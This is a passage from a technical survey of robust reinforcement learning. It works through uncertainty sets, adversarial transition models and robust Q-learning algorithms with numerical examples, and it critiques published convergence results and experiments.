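Rectangularity lets nature choose a different distribution every time the agent returns to the same state. This seems excessive if the simulator has the wrong friction coefficient, since the real floor has the same friction all day. Iyengar contrasts road traffic with data networks. Traffic conditions may well have changed by the time a driver returns to a junction, whereas a message may return to a node long before the delays in the network have changed.

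For rectangular sets, the extra freedom doesn't matter. For each state and action, let p*(·|s,a) be the distribution in U(s,a) that gives V* the lowest average. With these distributions in place of the minimum, TV* = V* becomes the ordinary Bellman equation for the kernel p*. So if nature fixes the kernel at p* before the planner picks a policy, the planner can achieve no more than V*, even if she knows p*. Nilim and El Ghaoui call this result perfect duality, meaning that the value of the game is the same whoever moves first. They also show that when the planning horizon is finite, nature may gain an advantage by changing the kernel over time, but with discounting this advantage shrinks geometrically as the horizon grows.

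In the contamination model, under the worst-case kernel p*, the agent moves to a worst state with probability ε at every step. The robust value is therefore the same whether the kernel changes once and permanently or an adversary chooses a new kernel at every step, as long as every kernel stays within the uncertainty set.

Iyengar remarks that a stationary policy, which always treats the same state the same way, is not optimal against a fixed kernel, because the agent could learn about the kernel as it goes. An agent that learns can earn more under kernels milder than p*, but it can't improve the guarantee, since p* may be the real kernel and no policy earns more than V* there.

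### When nature's choices are linked

Many real uncertainties aren't rectangular. If the floor in one room is more slippery than expected, the floor in the next room probably is too. A rectangular set omits this link, so its worst case combines the worst floor for each manoeuvre.

The three-state task shows how conservative a rectangular set can be. Suppose the engineer knows that one action leads from Start to Good with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, but she doesn't know which is which, because someone may have swapped two cables. The smallest rectangular set that covers both possibilities also contains a kernel in which both actions reach Good with probability only 0.1. Under that kernel, every policy is worth 0.47. But an agent that chooses its action by a fair coin toss before each move goes from Start to Good with probability 0.5 under either wiring, and this policy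 is worth 2.37.

A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, can represent this link. Nature still chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) explains that when nature chooses separately for every state and action, it effectively sees the agent's action before replying. Under s-rectangularity, it must commit before the agent acts, so the agent can gain by randomising. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) states that Bellman's principle still holds for s-rectangular sets and that they usually lead to better policies, for instance when the planner estimates the set from data.

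Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) use a record of past transitions to build a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They then look for the policy with the highest worst-case value over that region. With the same confidence, the policy achieves at least that worst-case value in the real system.

Memory can help as well when the links extend over time. If the cables stay as they are, the agent can toss a coin on its first trip, keep the chosen action for good if it led to Good, and otherwise switch for good. It ends up with the right action with probability 0.9, and its value is 3.60 with either wiring. No policy that ignores the past can guarantee more than 2.37. (This relies on there being only two possible wirings. If nature could also choose a kernel halfway between them, both actions would reach Good with probability 0.5 and the agent would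 have nothing to learn.)

For general sets, computing even the worst-case value of a single fixed policy is NP-hard. A method that did this quickly in every case would also give a fast method for a large class of problems that computer scientists have failed to solve efficiently for decades. Ou and Bi base their proof on one of these problems, satisfiability, which is to decide whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition on a list, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₅", holds.

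A simple process shows the connection. It draws one condition at random and visits a state for each of its terms. At the state for x₁, it escapes to a harmless state worth 0 with probability ξ₁, and otherwise moves on to the next term. At the state for "not x₂", it escapes with probability 1 − ξ₂. If it passes all the terms without escaping, it collects a reward of 1. The agent has no decisions to make. Nature picks each ξ between 0 and 1, but must use the same ξ₁ wherever x₁ appears. The expected reward is 0 only if escape is certain in every condition, and nature can arrange this exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the whole list. Finding nature's best reply therefore solves the puzzle.

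Rectangularity makes the problem easy by giving nature more options. If nature could pick ξ₁ separately at each appearance, it would make every escape certain, with no need to keep its choices consistent.

The set in this construction is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Bagnell and colleagues write in their abstract that the general problem is NP-hard but that convex sets make it tractable. According to Iyengar, they mean a separate convex set for each state and action, which already assumes rectangularity. Iyengar extends their result to sets that aren't convex. A finite list of possible distributions for each state and action also works, and Nilim and El Ghaoui note that a list of K distributions multiplies the computation by K. Ho and colleagues report a 2024 result that rectangularity for states, or for states and actions, is essentially the only structure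 that permits step-by-step planning whatever the rewards are.

### Contamination against total variation

The contamination set and the total variation set are both rectangular, so their operators differ only in the inner minimum. That difference can still change which action ranks higher. Suppose action A always leads to a state worth 10, and action B leads with equal probability to a state worth 20 or a state worth 0. The immediate rewards are the same, and no state is worth less than 0. An ordinary planner is indifferent, because both actions lead to an average value of 10.

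At ε = 0.1, the contamination set gives

A: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

B: 0.9 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0) + 0.1 × 0 = 9

A total variation set of level 0.1 lets the adversary move up to 0.1 of probability from any states to any others. For A, the adversary can only take probability from the state worth 10, so the average falls to 0.9 × 10 = 9. For B, the adversary takes the full 0.1 from the state worth 20, which changes the probabilities from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.6) and lowers the average to 8.

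The contamination adversary can't aim in this way. It replaces a tenth of the whole distribution, so it takes 0.05 from the state worth 20 and 0.05 from the state worth 0. The second half of this does no damage, because that probability goes straight back to the state worth 0. The formula shows the same thing: (1−ε)·E_p[V] + ε·min V depends on the action only through its ordinary average. How an action's outcomes spread around that average makes no difference, and a larger ε doesn't change this:

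| Level | Contamination: A | Contamination: B | Total variation: A | Total variation: B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The columns for A are identical because the simulator's transition for A is certain, and the two sets differ only where transitions are random. When a transition is certain, the adversary may move at most the given share of probability away from the predicted state under either set.

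The better answer depends on the kind of error the engineer expects. If the concern is a power cut that can happen during any action, A and B are equally exposed, and the contamination planner correctly rates them equally. If the simulator's odds for B's two outcomes may be wrong, B is more fragile, because its value drops by 2 if the chance of success is 0.4 instead of 0.5. Only the total variation planner at level 0.1 accounts for this. Raising ε to 0.2 lets a contamination planner include that error, but it also lowers the value of A to 8.

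For any level δ, the total variation adversary takes probability from the best reachable state first, then from the next best, until it has moved δ in total to a worst state. Iyengar's analysis leads to an equivalent formula:

worst-case E[V] = max over c of [ E_p[min(V, c)] − δ(c − min V) ]

where c is a cap on the values, at least as large as min V. For B the best cap is 20, which gives 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8. For A it is 10, which gives 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 9. (Iyengar measures distance by the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation. His lemma as printed also lacks a term that appears in the last line of its proof. Without it, the formula would always return the ordinary average.) Finding the cap means sorting the values and looking up the nominal probabilities of the best states, which is harder when the planner has only samples from p.

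### A reversed comparison in the literature

Wang and Zou correctly state in a remark that the contamination set lies inside the total variation set of the same level. If p′ = (1−ε)p + εq, then p′ − p = ε(q − p), so the distance from p to p′ is ε times the distance from p to q. Since the distance from p to q is at most 1, the distance from p to p′ is at most ε. Wang and Zou then conclude that the total variation set is "less conservative".

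The inclusion implies the opposite. An adversary with more kernels to choose from can do at least as much damage, so the total variation set is at least as conservative. Action B's worst case is 8 under total variation and 9 under contamination, while action A's is the same under both. The remark is also wrong for costs, which Wang and Zou use instead of rewards, because the maximum cost over a larger set can't be lower. The mistake doesn't affect their convergence theorems, which concern only the contamination set, but it could mislead an engineer into switching to total variation at the same level to get a less cautious policy.

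The comparison holds only when both sets have the same level. A total variation set of level 0.05 gives 9.5 for A and 9 for B, so it is less cautious about A than a contamination set of level 0.1 and equally cautious about B. An engineer who changes the shape of the set therefore has to choose the level again.

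## 2013 to 2021: First attempts to learn without being given the set

The planning methods in the previous section require the nominal kernel and the uncertainty set around it, but a learner in a simulator has only the transitions it observes. The first attempts to learn from these transitions each made a compromise. One still required the uncertainty sets in advance, another relaxed them until they contained impossible kernels, and a third replaced the worst-case calculation with a trained opponent.

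### Detecting harmful transitions

In *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Lim, Xu and Mannor (2013) consider an environment in which some state-action pairs are ordinary, with fixed but unknown transition probabilities, and the others are adversarial, with probabilities that can change at every visit. The learner receives an uncertainty set U(s,a) for every pair but is not told which pairs are adversarial. It observes the next state but not the distribution the adversary chose.

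Treating every pair as adversarial is safe but wasteful, while treating them all as ordinary can fail badly, as one of their examples shows. A safe action earns 0.18 per step. A second action leads to state X, from which the agent moves either to a good region that earns 0.25 per step or to state Y. From Y it moves either to the good region or to a bad one that earns 0.01 per step. A third action leads directly to Y.

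At first the adversary always sends the agent to the good region, and the learner tries the second and third actions for N steps each. Then the adversary switches both X and Y to their bad outcomes, and the learner spends another N steps on the second action, earning 0.01 per step. X and Y have now each had a good outcome half the time, so an ordinary learner values Y at (0.25 + 0.01)/2 = 0.13 and X at (0.25 + 0.13)/2 = 0.19. It still prefers X to the safe action, although it has earned an average of only 0.17 per step. The estimate treats the outcomes at X and Y as independent, but the adversary changed both at once.

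Lim and colleagues' algorithm, OLRM, starts by assuming that every pair is ordinary. It estimates transition probabilities by counting, and adds a bonus to rarely tried actions so that the learner explores them. Each pair also has to keep passing a test. After n visits, the learner adds up the values it predicted for the next state and subtracts the values of the states it actually reached. The pair fails if the difference exceeds

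5L · √(n · S · log term)

where L is the number of steps in an episode and S the number of states. From then on the learner plans for the worst distribution in U(s,a) at that pair.

At an ordinary pair, good and bad luck mostly cancel, so the difference after n visits grows no faster than about √n. A reviewer, in comments published by NeurIPS, worried that the threshold also grows, so an adversary could behave well for a long time and then do unlimited damage. Lim and colleagues replied that an adversary can make the difference grow in proportion to n, which eventually exceeds any multiple of √n. Detection can still take many visits. With five states, three actions, ten-step episodes and a 5% error probability, the threshold after a million steps is about 680√n. An adversary that makes every visit 5 units worse than predicted, half the largest possible loss, goes undetected for about 18,500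 visits.

The test detects only outcomes that are worse than predicted. An adversarial state-action pair can pass forever if its outcomes are never worse than predicted, and the learner keeps the extra reward.

The guarantee concerns regret, the difference between what a benchmark policy would earn and what the learner earns. The benchmark is the best worst-case policy of a planner who knows which pairs are adversarial and knows the exact probabilities of the others. With high probability, the regret over m episodes is at most of order

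S · L^(3/2) · √(A·m)

leaving out logarithms, where A is the number of actions. The bound on the average regret per episode therefore halves when the number of episodes quadruples. It has the same form as the bound for UCRL2, the algorithm for ordinary environments that OLRM extends, so not knowing which pairs are adversarial costs little in the long run. In a simulation of the example above, a version of OLRM earned more than the benchmark and UCRL2 earned less. This was the only experiment, and the reviewers complained that it was a single hand-built problem.

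Two reviewers also objected that the learner needs to know the sets U(s,a) in advance. Lim and colleagues answered that learning without them was one of their ultimate goals and that their paper was a first step. They also mentioned preliminary results for learning which of several nested sets is correct. In the abstract of the longer 2016 journal version, they call finding an appropriate description of the uncertainty a crucial and largely unaddressed issue. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning In Mdps With Partially Adversarial Transitions And Losses*, study a related problem in which a few fixed steps of each episode can be adversarial. Their regret bound for the general case grows by a factor of S√A with each additional adversarial step.

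OLRM can detect an adversary only if the adversary is active during learning. A simulator that always draws from the nominal kernel will pass every test with high probability, and the learner will end up with the ordinary policy for that simulator. A robot that trains in simulation therefore needs another way to prepare for disturbances that its training data don't contain.

### A set of perturbations that doesn't depend on the simulator

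Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, write every kernel in the uncertainty set as p + x, where x is a perturbation. The entries of x sum to zero, and the designer limits their size, for example by requiring x to lie in a ball of a given radius. In terms of rewards (Roy and colleagues minimise costs), the worst-case average then splits into two parts:

worst-case E[V] = E_p[V] + min over x of Σ x(s′)V(s′)

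The learner can estimate the first part from samples, as in ordinary Q-learning. The second part also depends on p, because p + x has to be a probability distribution. No entry of x may be lower than −p(s′), and the learner doesn't know p(s′).

Their solution is to drop this constraint. The larger set of perturbations, Û, contains every x of the permitted size whose entries sum to zero. Robust Q-learning then updates one entry after each transition:

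Q(s,a) ← (1−α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) + γ min over x in Û of Σ x(j)V(j) ]

The only change from ordinary Q-learning is the last term, which the learner can compute from its current values.

In the three-state task, the worst perturbation can produce an impossible distribution. With ordinary values of 4.26 for Start, 4.84 for Good and 3.84 for Bad, and a ball of radius 0.2, that perturbation is about (0.014, −0.148, 0.134), with the states in that order. Applied to going left from Start, it gives the valid distribution (0.014, 0.752, 0.234). But Good always leads to Start, so there it gives (1.014, −0.148, 0.134), which is invalid because one probability is negative and another exceeds 1. From Good, the worst valid distribution in the ball lowers the expected next value by 0.06, while the invalid one lowers it by 0.14.

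Another drawback of a ball is that if its radius is the same for every state-action pair, so is the penalty. In a task that never ends, this lowers all values by the same amount and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. In the example with γ = 0.9, every value falls by 1.28 and the gap between left and right stays the same, so ordinary Q-learning would have found the same policy. To change the policy, the designer has to give different state-action pairs perturbation sets of different sizes or shapes, which Roy and colleagues' framework allows.

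### The condition on the discount factor

The contraction proof in the previous section relied on an average of differences never exceeding the largest one, which can fail when some "probabilities" are negative. The absolute values of (1.014, −0.148, 0.134) sum to 1.296, so one update can enlarge an error by a factor of up to 0.9 × 1.296 ≈ 1.17.

Roy and colleagues measure the problem by β, the largest distance from any perturbation in Û to the nearest valid one, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences. They prove convergence if

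γ(1 + β) < 1

In the three-state task with radius 0.2, β is about 0.33, so γ has to be below about 0.75, an effective horizon of four steps. With γ = 0.9, β has to be below 0.11, which limits the radius to about 0.07. With γ = 0.99, the radius can be at most about 0.006.

The condition becomes stricter as the number of states grows. If a transition is certain and there are 100 states, β is ten times the radius. At γ = 0.9, the radius must then be below about 0.011. The adversary can therefore move less than 1% of the probability from one state to another, which gives very little protection against a bad simulator.

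Even when the condition holds, the learned values may be wrong. The error is guaranteed to be at most γβ/(1 − γ(1+β)) times the largest robust Q-value, which is 82% when γ = 0.9 and β = 0.05. The error is zero if every p is far enough from the boundary of the set of probability distributions that the dropped constraints don't matter. But p is on that boundary whenever some next state has probability zero, as happens in most large tables, where each state leads to only a few others.

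The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since with equal balls in the three-state task the update has exactly one fixed point at γ = 0.9, even at radius 0.2. Still, a designer who wants the theorem's guarantee has to choose a short horizon or a small set. Wang and Zou avoid this choice because every mixture (1−ε)p + εq is a valid distribution for any p. In Roy and colleagues' update, the observed next state still supplies the centre, and only the permitted perturbations no longer depend on p. Wang and Zou's criticism that the relaxed set is no longer centred on the simulator's kernel is therefore not quite right.

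### From tables to features

A table with one entry per state is impractical for most robots. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Least Squares Policy Iteration with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2020; also cited as Badrinath and Kalathil, 2021) instead approximates the value of a state by a weighted sum of features, such as a pole's angle and speed. Its algorithm, RLSPI, runs the current policy in the simulator and fits the weights by least squares, adding Roy and colleagues' relaxed penalty to each predicted value. It then switches to the policy that chooses the action with the highest estimated value in each state, and repeats.

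Fitting the weights can amplify errors, so the proof needs a further assumption. For some constant b below 1 and some exploration policy, every kernel P in the uncertainty set has to satisfy

γ · P(s′|s, policy's action) ≤ b · p(s′|s, exploration action)

for all states s and s′. Roy and colleagues use a similar assumption for their own version with features. It means that if exploration in the simulator never leads from s to s′, no kernel in the set may lead there either. That rules out hazards missing from the simulator, which the contamination model handles best. Even if the simulator can reach every state from every other, applying the inequality to a contamination set and summing over 100 next states shows that ε has to be below about 0.0011 at γ = 0.9.

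Summing both sides of the assumed inequality over s′ gives γ ≤ b, and the convergence theorem adds a condition that requires b < 1/2 even in the best case. The guarantee therefore covers only discount factors below 1/2, an effective horizon of less than two steps. Panaganti and Kalathil acknowledge that the assumption appears restrictive, but report that in practice the algorithm converges even when the condition on the discount factor fails.

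RLSPI policies were trained on three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, and then tested with random actions or with changed gravity, force and pole length. They did consistently better than policies from non-robust methods and about as well as those from robust methods that use neural networks. These results are encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain them, and the worst-case calculation may not either, since the experiments used spherical sets. The argument that equal balls leave the policy unchanged doesn't hold exactly for tasks that end or for approximate values, so the penalty may have helped in some other way.

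### Training an opponent

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) train a second agent to play the adversary instead of specifying an uncertainty set. The adversary applies forces to chosen points of a simulated robot, such as the feet of a walker, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. Training alternates between improving the robot's policy for a number of iterations against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed robot policy.

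The maximum force has a role similar to that of ε. With no force, this is ordinary training, and with too much, the robot can't complete the task and learning becomes unstable. Forces can represent errors that contamination models poorly. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect is like a small extra force at every contact. A contamination set may need an ε close to 1 to cover such a steady shift, but an adversary can imitate it with a weak push.

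For each task, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with RARL and 50 with the same learning method but no adversary. RARL's policies coped better with changes in mass and friction. Without any disturbance, the best RARL policy scored higher than the best policy trained without an adversary on two of the five tasks (5,444 against 5,093 for a running robot, and 5,854 against 5,418 for a walking one), the same on one and slightly lower on the other two. Training against an adversary therefore doesn't always reduce reward in the original environment.

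The method needs a simulator that lets the adversary interfere. Pinto and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a simulated adversary can have "super-powers", such as suddenly changing the friction. But the method can't be used to train in environments that only return the next state, such as a real test site or a closed program.

RARL also came without a proof of convergence. Alternating training can go round in circles. Suppose a robot chooses between two corridors and the adversary blocks one of them. If the adversary blocks the left corridor, the robot learns to go right, so the adversary learns to block the right one, and the robot goes back to the left. The robot's best policy is to choose at random, but a sequence of best replies never reaches it. Pinto and colleagues' agents change their policies gradually and can randomise, which may help, but nothing guarantees it. (Wang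 and Zou later reported that their robust Q-learning earned more than RARL, and varied less, on a simulated taxi task.)

Without a guarantee, an adversary that has stopped improving may still be far from the worst case. The robot's reward against it is then higher than the robust value, so an engineer can't treat that reward as the minimum to expect in deployment.

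## 2021: Robust Q-learning from single transitions

RARL has to train its adversary because nobody knows in advance which push will hurt a walking robot most. In the contamination model, the adversary acts with probability ε, and we know its best move is to send the agent to the state with the lowest value. Wang and Zou build this move into the Q-learning update. Their learner estimates values for the worst kernel in the contamination set around p by following a single sequence of states and actions in the simulator, which only has to return the next state.

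### Why one transition is enough

The worst-case expectation under contamination is

(1−ε)·E_p[V] + ε·min V

The unknown kernel p appears only in the first term, as an ordinary average. Suppose the learner replaces p with the crudest possible estimate, a distribution that puts probability 1 on the next state s′ it has just observed. The formula then gives

(1−ε)·V(s′) + ε·min V

This estimate can be far off for any single transition. But the simulator draws s′ from p, so V(s′) equals E_p[V] on average, and the whole expression equals the worst-case expectation on average, which makes it an unbiased estimate. The learner can therefore adjust its Q-values a little after each transition and let the errors cancel, without estimating p.

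Action B from the earlier comparison of uncertainty sets is equally likely to lead to a state worth 20 or a state worth 0. Its worst-case value at ε = 0.1 is 9. The one-transition estimate is 0.9 × 20 = 18 half the time and 0 the other half, so it also averages 9.

The same shortcut fails for other sets, because their worst-case expectations aren't linear in p. B's worst-case value under a total variation set of level 0.1 is 8. If the learner puts probability 1 on the observed state and builds a total variation set around that, the adversary can move a tenth of the probability to the worst state. The estimates are again 18 or 0, and they average to 9, which is the contamination value rather than the total variation value. The result is even worse with a Kullback–Leibler set. Every other distribution has infinite divergence from one that puts probability 1 on a single state, so the adversary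 can't change anything, and the estimates average to 10, the ordinary value.

*Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies this nonlinearity as the fundamental difficulty in learning from one sequence of transitions with such sets. It also calls the contamination model too conservative, because the adversary can pick a state regardless of its probability under p. This criticism is fair when the model is compared with Kullback–Leibler sets, but not with total variation sets of the same level.

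### The update rule

After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and landing in s′, the learner computes the target

r + γ(1−ε) · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) + γε · min over x of [ max over a′ of Q(x,a′) ]

where x runs over all states. It then moves Q(s,a) a fraction α of the way towards this target and leaves every other entry unchanged. At ε = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning.

In the three-state task with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, suppose that partway through training the largest Q-values are 2 at Start, 3 at Good and 1 at Bad, and that the entry for (Start, left) is 2. The agent goes left and lands in Good. The target is

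0 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 2.34

and with α = 0.5 the entry becomes 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2.34 = 2.17. Ordinary Q-learning would have used a target of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and arrived at 2.35. If the agent lands in Bad instead, both methods have a target of 0.9, because the adversary can't make things any worse. Left leads to Good 90% of the time, so the robust target averages 0.9 × 2.34 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.196. The robust Bellman operator gives the same number: 0.9 × [0.8 × (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1) + 0.2 × 1] = 2.196.

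The targets are also less noisy than in ordinary Q-learning. The adversary's term doesn't depend on s′, so it adds no randomness, and the factor 1−ε shrinks the term that does. In the example, the two possible targets differ by 1.44 instead of 1.8. But it is no easier to tell which action is better, because for given state values the differences between actions shrink by the same factor.

"Unbiased" here means unbiased given the current table. The table contains errors, so the minimum of several noisy entries tends to be too low and the maximum over actions tends to be too high. These biases disappear only as the entries converge.

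Like ordinary Q-learning, the method stores only the Q-values and no transition table. To find the minimum, the algorithm as written recomputes the value of every state at each step. Since each step changes only one Q-value, a program that keeps the state values in a suitable sorted structure can update the minimum with little computation.

### Convergence in the limit

Wang and Zou prove that the Q-values converge with probability 1 to the optimal robust Q-values if the step sizes have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite sum. The first condition lets the learner move as far as it needs to from any initial Q-table, and the second makes the effect of noise die out. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both conditions.

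The robust Bellman operator is a γ-contraction, so applying it repeatedly would converge if the learner could compute it exactly. The error from using one transition instead averages to zero, and its variance is at most γ²(1−ε)² times the largest squared Q-value. Convergence then follows from a standard theorem on noisy fixed-point iterations. Unlike Roy and colleagues' method, this one needs no condition on the discount factor beyond γ < 1.

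The theorem's only stated condition is on the step sizes, but convergence also requires the agent to keep visiting every state-action pair, because a pair's Q-value is updated only when the agent visits that pair. The assumption that the agent's movements settle into a stable long-run pattern appears only later, for the finite-time result.

### How many steps it takes

Two quantities describe how well a single sequence of transitions covers the table. The first, μ_min, is the long-run share of steps that the agent spends on its least visited state-action pair. If the agent visits all pairs equally often, 1/μ_min equals SA, the number of pairs. Otherwise, it is larger. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) calls this the information bottleneck.

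It can be very narrow. In a corridor of 20 cells, for example, one action might move the robot forward and the other send it back to the first cell, with both actions leading back from the last cell. A robot that chooses between them by coin toss spends about one step in a million in the last cell. The corridor has only 40 state-action pairs, but 1/μ_min is about two million.

The second quantity is the mixing time, t_mix, the number of steps after which the distribution of the agent's state is within total variation distance 1/4 of its long-run distribution, wherever the agent began. It is infinite in the three-state task because the agent is at Start on every second step, so the distribution always depends on where it began. The finite-time theorem therefore doesn't cover this example, although the update still works on it. A small chance of staying put at each step would make the mixing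 time finite.

Wang and Zou show that with high probability every Q-value is within an error of order η once the number of steps exceeds a constant times

1/(μ_min(1−γ)⁵η²) + t_mix/(μ_min(1−γ))

leaving out logarithms. The first term dominates when the required accuracy is high. The second hardly depends on accuracy and accounts for the time the agent needs to cover the table.

For this result the step size is constant instead of shrinking. The proof divides the sequence into long blocks, each long enough that with high probability the agent visits every pair at least half as often as expected. From block to block the initial error shrinks by a constant factor until it reaches a floor, whose height is proportional to √α. A smaller step size lowers the floor but slows the descent. (The floor should also be proportional to the largest robust value. That factor appears in the lemma behind the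 theorem, but the final inequality as printed leaves it out.)

Wang and Zou follow the proof in *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020), and their bound has the same form as the one there for ordinary Q-learning. They conclude that robust Q-learning is as fast as ordinary Q-learning up to a constant factor. This was true relative to the 2020 analysis, but researchers have since tightened the bound for ordinary Q-learning. According to Chen and colleagues, its leading term is now the same as when the learner can sample every state-action pair at will, with SA replaced by 1/μ_min, so it has (1−γ)⁴ in place of (1−γ)⁵. The robust bound doesn't include the contamination level ε, even though the contamination penalty is equivalent to a shorter horizon, which should make learning faster.

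The bound is very large even for small problems. A four-by-four grid with four actions has 64 state-action pairs, so 1/μ_min is at least 64. With γ = 0.96 and η = 0.1, the leading term exceeds 60 billion steps before constants. The blocks in the proof are also long. With 100 equally visited pairs, a mixing time of ten steps, a run of 100 million steps and δ = 0.05 in the theorem's failure probability, a single block takes about 12 million steps.

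*Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* calls the bound overly conservative, because the floor can dominate it, and finds much faster convergence in random mazes of up to 13 by 13 squares. It uses γ = 0.7 and a step size of 0.9, which the theorem doesn't allow. Large steps do little harm where transitions are nearly certain, since one observation then reveals almost everything about p(·|s,a), but the theorem has to cover much noisier tasks too.

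### Hazards that the simulator never visits

The user has to supply ε. The learner also needs the lowest value over all states, which it can get only from its own table. This is a problem for some of the hazards the contamination model is meant to handle.

Suppose the designer adds a state called Broken to the three-state task. The simulator never enters it, but the real robot might. The contamination set includes transitions to Broken, but the learner never visits it, so its row of the table keeps its starting value. If that value is 0, the minimum over state values stays at 0, and the learned value of Start falls from 3.09 to 1.35.

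That is correct if a broken robot earns nothing from then on. But if repairs make Broken worth −10, the learner cannot learn this and still uses a minimum of 0, so its estimate for Start is much too high to serve as a guarantee. This is consistent with the theorems, because if the agent never visits a state-action pair, μ_min is zero and the finite-time bound is infinite.

An error in the lowest value spreads to the whole table. If the learner holds that value d too high, every other value rises by

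γε/(1 − γ(1−ε)) · d

which is 0.64d for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2. Even when the simulator does reach the worst state, it may do so rarely, and then one of the most influential entries in the table is also one of the least accurate.

A designer who has thought of the hazard can start some simulator runs in the broken state or enter a pessimistic value for it by hand. If rewards are never negative, a starting value of 0 is a safe lower bound for any state the agent never visits. None of this helps with a hazard that is missing from the state space.

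### Replacing the table with features

Wang and Zou also present a version for tasks too large for a table. Like RLSPI, it uses a weighted sum of features, V(s) = θ·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of s and θ lists the weights. Unlike the table version, it only evaluates a given policy under the worst kernel and doesn't search for a better one.

When values are approximated from features, simple learning rules can diverge if the data come from a different policy than the one being evaluated. Here the data come from a different kernel, which Wang and Zou call "off-transition-kernel" learning. A usual correction would reweight each transition by how much more likely it is under the other kernel, but that requires knowing both kernels. Wang and Zou therefore extend TDC (temporal-difference learning with gradient correction), which performs a form of gradient descent on an explicit error measure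 J(θ).

To calculate J, one applies the robust Bellman operator for the given policy to the current approximation. The result usually isn't a weighted sum of the features, so one replaces it with the nearest function that is. J is the squared distance between this function and the current approximation, averaged over the states that the policy visits in the simulator. If J is zero, the approximation is consistent with its own one-step update.

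Gradient descent requires a smooth function, and the minimum over states has kinks wherever the identity of the worst state changes. In terms of rewards, the solution is to replace it with

soft minimum of V = −(1/ϱ) · log Σ exp(−ϱV(x))

where the sum runs over all states x and ϱ > 0 controls the sharpness. The robust values in the three-state task are 3.09, 3.71 and 2.71. With ϱ = 10 their soft minimum is 2.708, and with ϱ = 1 it is about 1.99.

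The soft minimum is never above the true minimum and at most log(S)/ϱ below it. A single application of the smoothed operator is therefore off by at most γε·log(S)/ϱ, and summing such errors over all later steps, with discounting, gives a total of at most

γε·log(S) / ((1−γ)ϱ)

For 1,000 states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, this is 1.24 at ϱ = 10 and 0.12 at ϱ = 100. The smoothing error always makes the value too low, so the smoothed value is still a valid lower bound, before any error from the features. However, a large ϱ makes the gradient change more abruptly and increases the constants in the convergence proof.

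The gradient of J is also hard to estimate because it is a product of two averages. An unbiased estimate would need two independent next states from the same state, but a single sequence provides only one. TDC therefore keeps a second set of weights as a running estimate of one of the two averages, and these weights usually learn faster than θ.

With step sizes proportional to 1/√T, the expected squared size of the gradient after T steps is at most of order log(T)/√T. Going from ten thousand steps to a million reduces this bound by a factor of about seven. The result guarantees only that the weights approach a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Ordinary TDC with linear features minimises a bowl-shaped function with a single lowest point. With the soft minimum, the function no longer has this shape, so a stationary point may be far from the best weights.

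The soft minimum is also hard to compute in the large or even continuous state spaces for which Wang and Zou introduce the method. It is a sum over every state, and the algorithm computes this sum and its gradient at each step. This is slow with a million states, and in a continuous space there is no such sum. A user would have to estimate it from a sample of states, which could easily miss the worst one, and the theorem doesn't cover that estimate.

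### Four experiments with the table version

Wang and Zou test robust Q-learning on three tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test problems. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a slippery four-by-four grid with holes in the ice. In CartPole, it balances a pole on a moving cart. In Taxi, it picks up a passenger and drives to a destination.

| Task | γ | Step size | Test environment | Compared with |
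| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrozenLake | 0.96 | 0.8 | clean | ordinary Q-learning |
| CartPole | 0.95 | 0.2 | clean | ordinary Q-learning |
| Taxi, first test | 0.8 | 0.3 | clean | ordinary Q-learning |
| Taxi, second test | 0.9 | 0.2 | worst-case | RARL |

For the tests in a clean environment, Wang and Zou first train the agents in a noisy version of the task. With probability ν the next state is chosen uniformly at random, and otherwise it follows the task's normal rules. The agents choose actions at random during training. Wang and Zou then run the learned policy in the normal task and average the discounted reward over 30 runs of 100 steps each. For FrozenLake and CartPole they try three settings: ν = 0.1 with ε = 0.1, ν = 0.05 with ε = 0.2, and ν = 0.1 with ε = 0.2.

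They report that robust Q-learning earns much more reward than ordinary Q-learning overall, and that its advantage grows with ν and ε. They interpret this as a growing benefit as the training and test environments become more different. But ε is a parameter of the learner and doesn't affect either environment, so only the learner changes between the first setting and the third. Comparing the second setting with the third isolates the effect of the mismatch, because ν doubles while ε stays at 0.2.

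### The clean environment is outside the set

These tests don't check the method's guarantee. The nominal kernel is the noisy one, because the samples come from it, and the clean kernel is the deployment kernel. In FrozenLake, a move can lead to at most three of the 16 cells under the normal rules. With ν = 0.1, each of the other cells has a nominal probability of 0.1/16 ≈ 0.006 and a clean probability of zero. These cells lose all of their nominal probability in deployment, so no ε below 1 satisfies the membership condition. The same is true in the other two tasks wherever the normal rules make a next state impossible.

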